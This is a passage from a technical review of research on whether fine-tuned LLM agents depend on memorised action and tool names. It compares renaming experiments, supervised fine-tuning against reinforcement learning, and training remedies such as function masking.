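$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{N}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2}\right)}$$

The standard error of a change after renaming is about 14 points for 20 tasks and 4 points for 200. The real error is probably somewhat smaller because the same tasks are used before and after renaming. Every change in Weather and Movie is less than two standard errors from zero, including a 25-point gain by the untrained Gemma 3 4B in Movie. In SciWorld and ALFWorld, which have 200 tasks each, the trained models lost between 14 and 31 points, far more than chance would normally produce.

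AgentBench's version of ALFWorld seems to have fewer than the 50 tasks Gu and colleagues list. The scores include 5%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%, which are impossible if an agent either passes or fails each of 50 tasks. Every score is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 tasks. If there were 20, the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM's fall from 40% to 0% with symbols was a difference of eight tasks.

### Whether agents fail because they keep the old names

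Counting calls to old names is one way to test this premise, but Lin and colleagues found a more direct one in their Sokoban experiments. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 3,981 positions from puzzles with one box on a 6-by-6 grid. A search program supplied the right move for each position. In every training prompt, the moves were called `Up`, `Down`, `Left` and `Right`.

The researchers gave the moves new labels and stated in the prompt what each one meant. One version used the numbers 1 to 4, another the letters A to D, and a third the mixed set `*`, `&`, `1` and `M`. A puzzle counted as solved if the agent pushed the box onto its target within 30 steps. With the original labels, Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles and Llama solved 92%. Neither model solved any puzzles with any of the new sets.

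The agents could have scored zero because they understood the labels but planned badly, or because they ignored the labels. To distinguish these, Lin and colleagues measured *validity*, the share of responses whose move was one of the labels allowed in that version, whether or not it was a good move. Validity was high early in training and then fell rapidly. The agents had mostly stopped writing the new labels, so bad planning could not be the main problem.

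The researchers then built "fake" environments to test whether the agents were still using the old labels. The prompt listed the numbers 1 to 4, but the game accepted only `Up`, `Down`, `Left` and `Right`. An agent that followed the new prompt or was confused by it would fail, and only one that ignored the new labels and played as before could succeed. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%, almost as many as in the original game.

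They repeated the experiment with General Points, a card game in which the player combines four numbers into a formula that equals 24. In the 10,000 training examples, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In one test, the prompt set their value to 5. The fake version also gave new values in the prompt but still scored answers with these cards counting as 10. This game changes the meaning of a card instead of the name of an action, but the agent again has to use a definition from the current prompt.

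To see whether fixed labels were responsible, Lin and colleagues also trained models on varied labels. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words and listed in the prompt the move each one stood for. As in the earlier four-move calculation, a model could no longer reach a low loss by ignoring the list. For General Points, they used several sets of card values, such as 8 for all three cards, or 7, 8 and 9.

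This table gives success rates in per cent. "New" means numbered moves in Sokoban and face cards worth 5 in General Points. The last column is the original score minus the new and fake scores, and it roughly measures the loss that use of the old labels or values does not account for:

| Training | Game | Model | Original | New | Fake | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Sokoban | Qwen | 98 | 0 | 93 | 5 |
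| Fixed | Sokoban | Llama | 92 | 0 | 90 | 2 |
| Fixed | General Points | Qwen | 61 | 23 | 1 | 37 |
| Fixed | General Points | Llama | 71 | 0 | 68 | 3 |
| Varied | Sokoban | Qwen | 91 | 89 | 0 | 2 |
| Varied | Sokoban | Llama | 91 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| Varied | General Points | Qwen | 78 | 71 | 0 | 7 |
| Varied | General Points | Llama | 82 | 64 | 0 | 18 |

With fixed labels, use of the old labels or values explains nearly all the loss in three of the four cases. With varied labels, success in the new versions rose sharply and success in the fake ones disappeared. The change had a small drawback in Sokoban, where Qwen's success rate on the original puzzles was 7 points lower.

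Qwen's result in General Points is the exception. Its score fell by more than half when the card values changed, but its answers were almost never right under the old values. Its validity also stayed moderate, so it often applied the new values correctly. It may have made more arithmetic mistakes with the new hands, or mixed old and new values within one answer, which would make the answer wrong under both. The size of the drop alone would not have distinguished this case from Llama's.

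PIPE has no equivalent of the fake environments in its main results, because it always rejects the old names. One could add a lenient version in which the prompt lists only the new names but the environment also accepts the old ones. The share of the loss that comes from old names would then be

$$\frac{s_{\text{lenient}} - s_{\text{strict}}}{s_{\text{orig}} - s_{\text{strict}}}$$

where $s_{\text{strict}}$ is the score when the environment rejects old names. If an agent scored 80 originally, 40 in the strict version and 70 in the lenient one, old names would account for three quarters of its loss.

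*ALIAS* (2026) makes a similar comparison for specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how computer systems behave. When the grade depended on the names in the answer, renaming made Claude Opus 4.8 fail 15 of 90 tasks that it had passed before and pass two that it had failed. With a grade based on the specification's behaviour, it newly failed nine tasks and newly passed three. The net loss was 13 tasks under the first grade and six under the second, so about half of the 13-task loss depended on the requirement to use particular names.

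Some of PIPE's failures clearly have other causes. In the database run where the agent invented questions from the user, it used the correct new name, `Reply`, to give its answer. Its mistake was answering too early.

This is a single example and may not be typical of the database environment. There, the 70-billion-parameter AgentLM fell from 42% to 2% when synonyms replaced the action names, and its Interface Reliance was consistent with almost always choosing the old names. The 13-billion-parameter version stayed at 38%.

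Old-name calls and lower scores can also occur separately. The trained Gemma 3 4B lost 25 points in Movie without making any old-name calls, although this drop amounts to only five tasks. In SQLGym, the trained Qwen3-8B made 2.3 old-name calls per task with the synonym and still scored slightly higher than with the original name.

### Whether fine-tuning caused the reliance

For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues tested the same models before and after trajectory-SFT. If renaming adds some difficulty for every model, one can remove it by subtracting the renaming change before training from the one after:

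$$D = \Delta_{\text{after}} - \Delta_{\text{before}}$$

For the four open models, $D$ is between −16 and −25 points in SciWorld, between −11 and −27 in ALFWorld, and between −6 and −8 in WebShop. The correction matters most for Gemma 3 4B in WebShop, where the trained model lost 23 points but the untrained one also lost 14.5.

However, subtraction treats a point as equally easy to lose at any score, even though an agent with a high score has more points to lose. In the shop, training made Gemma 3 4B lose more points under new names, but the share of its score that it kept rose from 49% to 73%. In SciWorld, training made Gemma more sensitive to renaming by both measures, and the share it kept fell from 86% to 63%. The share fell for all four models in both SciWorld and ALFWorld, so the evidence that training increased their sensitivity is much stronger there than in the shop.

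Lv and colleagues found a similarly mixed result on 880 test questions when they replaced the name of one tool at a time with a random identifier such as `Tool_a2fb`. Depending on the tool, Qwen2.5 7B lost 6 to 8 percentage points of accuracy before fine-tuning and 14 to 22 points after 800 training steps. But its accuracy with the original names was only 29% before fine-tuning, compared with 82% after. It kept 74% to 79% of that accuracy before fine-tuning and 73% to 83% after, so fine-tuning made no clear difference to the share it kept.

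Renaming did change the kind of error. When the distance tool had a random name, invalid calls rose from 14% to 19% of the untrained model's calls and from about 0.1% to 9.5% of the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning had almost eliminated invalid calls only when the tool kept its familiar name. These figures do not show how many of the invalid calls used the old name. Between 200 and 800 training steps, the share of accuracy the model kept after renaming rose for two of the three renamed tools, although Lv and colleagues write that robustness declined as training continued.

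The AgentBench comparison has no such control because it lacks scores for the Llama 2 models from which AgentLM was fine-tuned. AgentLM and OpenAI's models differ in size, age and all their earlier training. OpenAI has not published what its models were trained on, and the original WebShop has been public since 2022, so some of these models may also have learned from text containing `search` and `click`. "Untrained" here means only that a model did not receive the fine-tuning under study.

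Testing the original Llama 2 models would help, but their scores might not show much. The smallest one did so badly on the shopping task that its score had little room to fall. Its calls would be more informative, because they would show whether it wrote `click` when the prompt listed only `select`. Agent-FLAN, which was also trained on AgentBench runs, fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols. This suggests that training contributed to AgentLM's collapse, but both models are built on Llama 2, so the base model may also have contributed.

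Trajectory-SFT can also damage a model in ways unrelated to names. After training, even with the original names, Qwen3-8B fell from 88% to 20% in Wordle and from 80% to 16% in the maze, and Gemma 3 12B fell from 85% to 15% in Movie. The training data included runs from all three environments, so unfamiliar tasks cannot explain these losses. Training on those runs may have weakened a more general ability, such as careful reasoning before each action. A model that follows its prompt less carefully would also do worse after renaming, even if it had not learned to rely on the old names.

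Isolating the effect of fixed names requires fine-tuning the same model on the same tasks with varied names. Lin and colleagues did this for Sokoban by using random labels. After training on varied labels, success on the numbered version was 89% to 91%, compared with 0% after training on fixed labels. The models' failure to read new labels therefore came from the repetition of the same four labels, not from fine-tuning itself. AgentGym's before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of fixed names from that of fine-tuning.

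Models can also favor certain names before any agent training. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, found that small models often call nonexistent tools with plausible names. They attributed this to naming conventions from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and developed PA-Tool, a method that renames the tools to suit the model.

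PA-Tool gives a model the description of a tool and has it propose a name 32 times. It then looks for the proposal that has the most close variants among the others. If $d(s_i, s_j)$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into another, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest proposal, the score of name $s_i$ is

$$\phi(s_i) = \text{the number of } j \neq i \text{ with } d(s_i, s_j) \leq 0.2\,\ell_{\max}$$

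A high score means the model keeps producing nearly the same name, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of familiarity. The highest-scoring proposal becomes the tool's new name. On MetaTool, a test of tool selection, this renaming reduced Llama 3.1 8B's calls to plausible but nonexistent tools by 80%.

Fine-tuning reduced the benefit of these names but did not remove it. On RoTBench, another test, the new names raised the original Llama model's accuracy in choosing tools from 58.1% to 68.6%. The gain fell to 4.7 points after fine-tuning on about 2,500 examples from MetaTool, and to 2.8 points after about 5,000. RoTBench has only 105 test cases, so the last gain is three cases. Still, the pattern suggests that a fine-tuned agent's preferences can come from pretraining as well as from its recorded runs.

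The new names may have helped partly because they were clearer. Three people with software development experience compared the old and new names of 199 tools. They preferred the new name in just over half of their judgements and the old one in about a tenth. For example, `Figlet` became `ascii_converter`, which is probably more helpful even to a reader who knows neither tool. When people rewrote the names by hand, Llama's accuracy in choosing between similar tools rose from 61.5% to 69.3%, close to the 70.4% with PA-Tool, so familiarity to the model may have added little beyond clarity.

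In a separate experiment that supports a role for exposure, Lee and colleagues trained four models for up to 100 passes on text containing tool names and descriptions. The familiarity score rose in all four, by up to 25.8%. This fits both explanations of a naming habit, since a name can appear often in pretraining data or in recorded agent runs.

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that misleading names steered models' answers about code, and that none of the tested prompts or fine-tuning methods eliminated the effect. Names mattered less when the nearby code was enough to determine the answer. By analogy, an action's old name may have the most influence where the prompt describes the action poorly, even in a model that was never trained on recorded runs.

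### Whether reliance on names rules out understanding

Gu and colleagues describe two effects of trajectory-SFT, semantic learning and interface shortcuts, and allow for both in the same agent. In Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, Qwen trained with fixed action labels learned something general about pushing boxes, but could use it only with those four labels. It solved no puzzles under new labels. With the old labels, it solved 64% of puzzles on a 10-by-10 grid, although it had trained only on 6-by-6 grids, and 35% of puzzles with two boxes.

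An agent can also mix the two ways of choosing a name. In the notation used earlier for the reading and lookup policies, suppose it relies on lookup with probability $\lambda$ at each step:

$$p = (1 - \lambda)\,p_{\text{read}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{look}}$$

Under the training interface, $p_{\text{read}}$ and $p_{\text{look}}$ are equal, so $p$ is the same for every value of $\lambda$. A pure reader, a pure lookup agent and any mixture of the two therefore fit the recordings equally well. With new names, an agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ would write an old name about twice in 20 steps and choose correctly the rest of the time. The value of $\lambda$ could also differ between actions, for example if the agent uses a memorised name for a common command but reads the prompt for a rare one.

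The AgentGym scores fit a mixture in some environments. This table shows how many points trajectory-SFT added with the original names, followed by the average number it added with the two sets of new names:

| Model | SciWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.9 → 10.3 | 23.0 → 1.5 | 57.4 → 49.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.0 → 21.1 | 23.5 → −3.8 | 70.5 → 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.1 → 10.3 | 5.0 → −12.5 | 75.7 → 68.6 |
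| Qwen3-14B | 26.6 → 9.2 | 4.5 → −7.0 | 79.3 → 73.3 |

With new action names, the agents kept 85% to 93% of their gain from training in WebShop and 30% to 46% in SciWorld. If training had taught them only to write particular strings, it should have added nothing under the new names. The agents had therefore learned something that did not depend on the names, but in SciWorld they could use only part of it when the names changed. If training had taught them only what the actions do, the gains should have been about the same with either set of names, apart from any difficulty that renaming added.

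In ALFWorld, by contrast, three of the four models did worse under new names after training than before it. These models had been able to read the new commands, and training made them less able or less likely to do so. A low score after renaming can therefore mean that an agent no longer uses an ability it once had, rather than that it never learned what `go to` or `take` does.

The gain that survives renaming can also reflect more than understanding. Part of it can come from the basic skills that Zeng and colleagues identified, such as keeping to the required format and not repeating the same action. Part can also come from shortcuts that do not involve names. For example, a shopping agent might always open and buy the first product in the results without comparing it with the request. If the agent copied `press` from the prompt, this routine would earn the same score in the renamed store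 as before.

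## Imitation, reinforcement learning and the variety of training data

Most of the agents that failed under new action names had learned by imitating recordings that used a single set of names, so either imitation or the lack of variety in the data could have caused the failures. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban results suggest the data was the cause, because agents trained by imitation could use new names once the names in training varied. Other researchers attribute the failures to imitation itself and expect reinforcement learning (RL) to do better.

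### New rules for a card game and a street map

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue that models generalize better from reinforcement learning (RL) than from imitation through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They first used SFT to teach Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta that takes text and images, to answer in the right format. They then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using equal amounts of computation.

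One task was General Points, the card game that Lin and colleagues also used. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the agent followed directions through city streets. In training, it chose its turns from eight compass words, such as `north` and `southwest`. In the test, the prompt listed `left`, `right`, `slightly left` and `slightly right` instead.

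This table gives the results under the new rules, as the percentage of card hands solved or of navigation steps that were correct:

| Task | After the first round of SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL raised every score, though its gains in the card game were small, while more SFT lowered every score. The same pattern appeared when the pictures changed but the rules stayed the same. After training on routes in New York, RL raised the score on routes in nine cities from 17% to 78%, while more SFT lowered it to 11%.

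The navigation task is close to a renaming test, but the new words also work differently, because the meaning of `left` depends on which way the agent is facing and the meaning of `north` does not. The fall to 1.3% probably overstates how much the agent had lost. The commands `forward()` and `stop()` kept their names, but the published example routes begin with a turn. A run ends after two failed tries at a step, so an agent that cannot name the first turn never gets to go forward.

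The comparison also favours RL because the agent could correct its answer after feedback at test time. The RL agent had practised this, while the SFT examples contained only correct first answers. This practice mattered, since RL improved the card score under the new rule by 6 points when training allowed ten tries per hand, but by only 0.5 points when it allowed one.

Chu and colleagues therefore also tried SFT on card-game records that included mistakes and feedback. The model still got worse under the new card values, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself and not from its data. That conclusion is too strong. The records varied only in their mistakes, with face cards still always counting as 10, and SFT did much better on new card values once Lin and colleagues varied the values in training.

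RL also depended on the SFT that came before it. Without SFT, the model gave long, rambling answers from which the researchers could not extract a usable reward, and RL failed to improve it. Too much SFT was also a problem. RL could not fix a navigation model that had trained so long on compass words that it got fewer than 1% of steps right with the new words.

### Twelve tools and many kinds of change

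Lv and colleagues compared the two methods using their 12 software tools for looking up places, distances and ticket prices. They replaced the names of real places in Beijing with random strings and used different places for training and testing, so the agent could not answer from memory. In a typical task, the agent had to find the location for a phone number, using one tool to get the place's name and another to get its coordinates.

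They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and another with RL on 6,050 items, until both stopped improving on the ordinary test. Both agents trained with a single set of tool names. The RL reward was 80% for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. On the ordinary test, the RL agent scored 91%, the SFT agent 82% and the untrained model 29%.

The researchers then changed one tool at a time, in five ways:

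- They made a small insertion in the name, so that `search_map_coordinates` became `search_for_map_coordinates`.
- They replaced the name with a synonym, such as `lookup_location_latlong`.
- They replaced it with a random identifier, such as `Tool_c3d8`.
- They kept the familiar name but changed the description to rule out the tool's old use, and added a new tool that did the old job.
- They made the familiar tool return an error that named a replacement.

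The table shows how much of its ordinary accuracy each model kept, in per cent. The three figures in each cell are for changes to the distance, coordinates and adult-price tools, and a figure above 100 means that accuracy rose:

| Change | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small insertion | 97 / 103 / 100 | 99 / 99 / 81 | 100 / 98 / 100 |
| Synonym | 94 / 82 / 102 | 99 / 92 / 95 | 100 / 100 / 96 |
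| Random identifier | 77 / 79 / 74 | 73 / 83 / 81 | 96 / 100 / 87 |
| Old use forbidden | 78 / 65 / 70 | 63 / 69 / 50 | 75 / 80 / 70 |
| Error names a replacement | 80 / 78 / 79 | 71 / 79 / 59 | 97 / 99 / 97 |

The SFT agent handled most synonyms and small insertions well. The exception was `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, where adding one digit reduced its accuracy by almost a fifth. The RL agent kept more of its accuracy in nearly every case, and the two agents differed most in the last three rows.

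The test with a forbidden use is the most revealing, because the familiar name and the stated meaning point to different tools. The SFT agent called the forbidden tool 8% to 23% of the time, depending on the tool, and the RL agent 0% to 6%. Such a call does not prove that the agent ignored the description, since in one failed run the agent wrote that the distance tool now returned only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, then used it anyway to answer a question about other places.

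The error that names a replacement resembles the message in Gu and colleagues' renamed environments, where agents often repeated the rejected name. Lv and colleagues scored how quickly an agent gave up the old tool with

$$e^{-(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of failed calls to it. An agent that moves on after one failure scores 1, and one that tries twice scores 0.37. The SFT agent averaged 0.12 to 0.32, the RL agent about 0.99 or higher, and the untrained model 0.72 to 1. The untrained model could already follow such messages, so SFT had weakened an existing ability. When a tool returned an empty result without naming a replacement, SFT and RL did about equally well.

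Another test changed a tool's rule but kept its name. In training, the adult-price tool returned half the full price. In the test, it returned a tenth, and its description gave the new rule. The SFT agent kept 84% of its accuracy and the RL agent lost none. In one run, the SFT agent received a discounted price of 18.8 and correctly wrote that the factor was 0.1, but then gave the full price as 94 instead of 188. That is the answer for a factor of 0.2, the factor for child tickets in training.

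Both methods failed when the researchers reversed the order in which tools depended on each other. In training, for example, one tool turned a phone number into a name, and in the test its replacement turned a name into a phone number. The SFT agent scored 40% and the RL agent 44%, each about 48% of its ordinary accuracy. In their reasoning, both agents often assumed the old order, although the documentation stated the new one. New tool names alone are unlikely to explain this failure, since the RL agent kept 96% of its accuracy, and the SFT agent 72%, when the whole task moved to medical registration and all 12 tools had new names.

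The main patterns also appeared when the researchers replaced the distance tool with a real mapping service and trained both agents again.

### Whether robustness falls as training continues

Lv and colleagues' claim that SFT agents become less robust the longer they train conflicts with the partial recovery on the forbidden-use test. For the adult-price tool, the loss shrinks from 67.7 to 50.4 between steps 200 and 800. These figures are percentages of the model's ordinary accuracy, not percentage points:

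| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with the old use forbidden | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 20.6 | 30% |
| SFT, 200 steps | 65.6 | 21.1 | 68% |
| SFT, 400 steps | 80.8 | 37.3 | 54% |
| SFT, 800 steps | 82.3 | 40.8 | 50% |
| RL, 40 steps | 54.0 | 44.2 | 18% |
| RL, 280 steps | 91.4 | 64.3 | 30% |

The first 200 steps of SFT more than doubled ordinary accuracy but hardly changed accuracy on the forbidden-use test. Both then rose. The coordinates tool recovered in the same way, but for the distance tool the share lost grew from 22% to 37%. The claim therefore holds for only one of the three tools between steps 200 and 800.

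It fits RL better. The share that the RL agent lost on this test grew for all three tools during training, even though its accuracy on the test also rose. RL seems to have slowed the agent's growing reliance on familiar names but not prevented it.

### Giving imitation better data

In these comparisons, the RL agent learned from many attempts at each problem, while the SFT agent often had only one correct solution to imitate. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, such as science and planning. RL with eight attempts per problem raised the model's average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

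For SFT, the researchers varied who wrote the solutions and how many there were. The sources were Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and the RL-trained copy of the student itself:

| Source of the solutions | One correct solution per problem | As many solutions as RL used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained copy | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

With enough data from the right source, imitation matched RL. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but this is within the measurement error, and the researchers trained each model only once. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

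Variety mattered more than the amount of computation. Training repeatedly on fewer solutions gave worse results than training once on many different ones. About 70% of the solutions in the largest sets had wrong final answers, yet adding them helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that these solutions contain useful correct steps.

This result is less favourable to ordinary trajectory-SFT than it first appears, because the best data came from a model already trained with RL, and getting such data requires doing the RL first. Recorded agent runs usually come from a stronger model, as in the first row of the table, where SFT was still 7 points behind RL with the largest data set.

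Some of the gap may come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model that imitated one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, where guessing would give about 10%. The scoring program probably could not parse most of its answers. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of this model's gap to RL. Imitation may have trained the model to use the answer format of the maths data even on tests that required a different one.

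### A theorem about coverage

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. They used a language model to label the methods in the training solutions and found 138, many of them uncommon. A model trained without the solutions that used the rarest methods applied such methods successfully 40 times on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 times for a model trained with those solutions.

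They also proved a version of this idea for a very simple network. Each question has $K$ correct answers, which stand for different solution methods. A training prompt mixes filler with cues, and each cue points to one of the answers. A test prompt contains only one kind of cue, so only one answer is right. Let $p_k$ be the share of a question's training examples that give answer $k$. For SFT, the theorem states that

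$$p_k \geq \frac{1}{\log K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{error of order } K^{-3} \qquad\qquad p_k \leq \frac{1}{K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{probability of the right answer} \leq \frac{1}{2}$$

where each condition applies to all the answers in the test. SFT thus generalises to methods that the data cover well enough and can fail on the rest. RL reaches an error of order $K^{-3}$ for every method.

The proof needs strong assumptions:

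- The network has a single attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each token. Its output layer is fixed and already links every cue to the right answer.
- The vectors that represent different tokens are all perpendicular to each other.
- In the SFT data, one answer per question is common and all the others become vanishingly rare as $K$ grows.
- There are many more answers per question than questions, and the prompts are much longer still.
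- Each method takes one large training step from zero, and RL uses the exact expected reward instead of a sample of attempts.

The coverage condition is also strict. The shares for a question add up to 1, so at most $\log K$ answers can have a share of $1/\log K$ or more. As a rough illustration, with $K = 1{,}000$ the threshold is about 14%, so at most six answers can reach it. The theorem gives no result for shares between 0.1% and 14%.

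If we treat action names as the "methods", a name that never appears in the recordings has a share of zero, and a model trained by imitation should have trouble with it. But the guarantee for RL does not extend to new names, because the theorem assumes that every correct answer earns a reward during training, and a store that accepts only `search` never rewards `find`. The experiments did not test renamed actions either, so they are better evidence for the value of varied data in general than for any claim about interfaces.

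### Reinforcement learning can overfit to prompts too

RL agents can also come to depend on the wording of their training prompts. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) found this in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. They used RL to train small models (78 million to 1.3 billion parameters in the main tests) on household tasks and the grid game BabyAI. They wrote the prompt, which gave the goal, possible actions, observation and inventory, in four formats: separate lines, the same lines in another order, tagged sections and ordinary prose.

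After training with the first format, two of the models completed over 90% of the household tasks. Success fell by more than 30% when the same information was given as prose, and the tagged format caused a similar drop in BabyAI. The program only compared the probabilities of the listed actions, so the agents could not write an invalid name and must have failed by choosing the wrong actions.

Training on all four formats made success rates more even across formats but lowered the highest one. On a fifth, unseen format, these agents completed 66% to 80% of the household tasks. Aissi and colleagues raised this to between 76% and 92% by adding a training term that made the model's internal representation of a situation more similar across formats. Prompt variety thus matters for RL as well as for imitation.

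These models are small and old by current standards, but Lv and colleagues found a related weakness in 2026. The RL agent kept 82% of its accuracy when they reworded the users' requests and 67% when they surrounded the requests with irrelevant chat, while the SFT agent kept 95% and 91%. The RL agent also scored lower than the SFT agent on these requests, at 61% against 75% with the added chat. RL was therefore less robust than SFT to changes in the requests, although it was more robust to changes in the tools.

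### What reinforcement learning can and cannot correct

One reason RL might reduce reliance on names is that an agent learns from its own mistakes. In the form of RL that Lv and colleagues and Hou and colleagues used, the model makes $G$ attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

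Reinforcement learning makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If an agent ignores an error message and fails, training makes it less likely to ignore one again. In ordinary trajectory-SFT, the model trains only on the teacher's runs, so its own failures are not penalized. Lv and colleagues suggest that the penalties in RL make an agent attend to the tools' descriptions.

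A second possible reason is that RL changes the model less. An RL agent trains on text that it already tends to write, whereas SFT pushes it towards another model's wording. Hou and colleagues cite a study by Rajani and colleagues in which RL changed the parameters less and SFT could overwrite earlier skills. The RL agent also kept the untrained model's habit of switching tools after an error, which fits this explanation. Lin and colleagues penalised changes to the starting model and found that this partly preserved the use of new labels, which fits it too.

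However, the sandbox comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from the effect of how much the model changed. The learning rate, which scales each update, was 30 times as high for SFT as for RL. A slower SFT run might have kept more of the original behaviour. Staying close to the starting model also can't fully explain the RL agent's result, because with random identifiers the agent kept a larger share of its accuracy than the untrained model did.

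Neither reason removes the ambiguity of a fixed interface. In the earlier mixture of reading and lookup, the probability $\lambda$ of using a remembered name has no effect on what the agent writes under the training names. If $p_\lambda$ is the distribution of its runs, the expected reward is therefore the same for every $\lambda$:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\lambda}\left[r(\tau)\right] = 0$$

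If a store always accepts `click`, an agent gets the same reward whether it reads the action's name or writes it from memory. Any preference for reading must therefore come from the starting model or from the way training changes it.

Changing the names during RL would penalize the use of remembered names, but the agent must succeed at least occasionally to learn from this. If a purchase takes five calls and the agent writes each new name with a probability of only 0.1, about one run in 100,000 will get all five right at the first try. When every attempt in a group fails with the same reward, none is better than the average, so the agent learns nothing from that group. This may be why RL could not fix Chu and colleagues' overtrained navigation model. It also suggests that developers should vary the names before imitation makes the agent nearly certain to use the old ones. Lv and colleagues'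 own remedy adds altered names to the SFT data.

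## Training methods that reduce reliance on names

In Sokoban, giving the four moves random labels was enough to make agents read their prompts. This is harder to do with software tools, because an agent may have dozens of them, each with several arguments. An agent that can't rely on names may instead use another cue, such as a tool's place in the list. Researchers have tried hiding the names, rewriting the recordings, varying the whole interface, and penalising agents for changing their choices when only the interface changes.

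### Hiding the names

*Function masking* replaces tool names with random strings during training. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Hammer* for models small enough to run on a user's device. They were concerned that the same name can mean different things in different programs. A function called `fetch_data` might read from a database in the training examples and from an outside service later, and a setting called `timeout` might expect a number in one program and the text "10s" in another.

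For each training example, a program gives every available function and every argument a random name, then rewrites the correct answer to match. If the user asks for 1 + 2, `add(a, b)` might become `xK4q(p7, r2)`, and the correct answer would be `xK4q(p7=1, r2=2)`. The program also randomises the arguments' default values and moves them into the descriptions. The model then has to choose the right function from its description.

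The researchers made a second change at the same time. Training on function calls had made their models call a function even when none suited the request, so they added 7,500 examples in which the right function was missing and the correct answer was an empty list. Their main results therefore reflect both changes.

The fairest comparison is with xLAM, a family of models from Salesforce, because Lin, Wen and colleagues applied their method to the model xLAM was made from, DeepSeek-Coder, and used the same 60,000 function-calling examples. They averaged F1 scores, which penalize both wrong and missing calls, over five sets of test questions. With about 7 billion parameters, the masked model averaged 74.9 and xLAM 67.7. With 1.3 billion, the averages were 70.9 and 66.8. On one test, the larger masked model scored 83.4 to xLAM's 57.5, but on another the smaller masked model scored 77.2 to xLAM's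 83.7.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on one collection of tools learned that collection more slowly when a larger share of the examples was masked, but it did better on a different collection.

Later projects adopted masking. *ToolRL* (2025) describes a widely used recipe for reinforcement learning with tools that takes 1,000 of its 4,000 training examples from the masked Hammer data. *ResT* (2025) uses the same mixture. *ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used masking to train a model that judges each part of a function call as another model writes it. Some "ordinary" tool training therefore already includes hidden names, which matters when newer methods are compared against it.

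Hiding names has a drawback, because good names help agents. In a test reported in *Live API-Bench* (2025), three agents had to use functions named only "func" and a number. The functions kept their descriptions, but the agents' scores still fell slightly on one set of tasks and severely on two others. The choice of replacement also matters. In *Lomekwi*, nonsense words led Claude Opus to invent a fantasy game, random strings such as `5GOSZE6r` were too awkward to handle reliably, and single letters worked best.

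### Separating format from reasoning

Training on recorded runs teaches a model what to do next and how to format its answer. Many recordings use a fixed template, with a thought, an action and the action's input under separate labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Agent-FLAN* that models learned the template much faster than the content. The loss on the format had fallen to 0.04 while the loss on the content was still 0.54.

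They therefore rewrote the runs as conversations. Instead of filling in a template, the model answers a series of short requests, such as one for the next tool and then one for its arguments. The model is trained only on its replies, so it does not learn to produce the fixed wording of the requests. A few extra examples include requests for the standard formats, so that the model can still write them when necessary. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this raised the score on T-Eval, a test of tool use, from 61.8 to 64.9. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the score rose from 25.4 to 27.9.

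Chen and colleagues also divided the training data by skill and halved one part at a time. Both scores rose slightly when they halved the examples about choosing a function's name, but fell when they halved the reasoning examples. The loss on choosing names also fell faster than the loss on reasoning, perhaps because models memorise names early, or perhaps because choosing a name is an easier task. By reducing the parts the model learned quickly, the researchers cut the training text from 37.3 to 18.1 million tokens and slightly improved both scores.

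A third change discouraged the model from calling tools that do not exist and from using tool formats in ordinary conversation. On a test of such errors, Agent-FLAN scored 89.1, compared with 84.5 for a model trained with the AgentTuning method on the same amount of data.

When Gu and colleagues renamed the actions, Agent-FLAN's scores often changed less than AgentLM's, and its average score rose by about 2 points in three of AgentBench's six environments. They noted that this fits Agent-FLAN's aim of not overfitting to a format, but called the link correlational because they had not tested its training changes separately.

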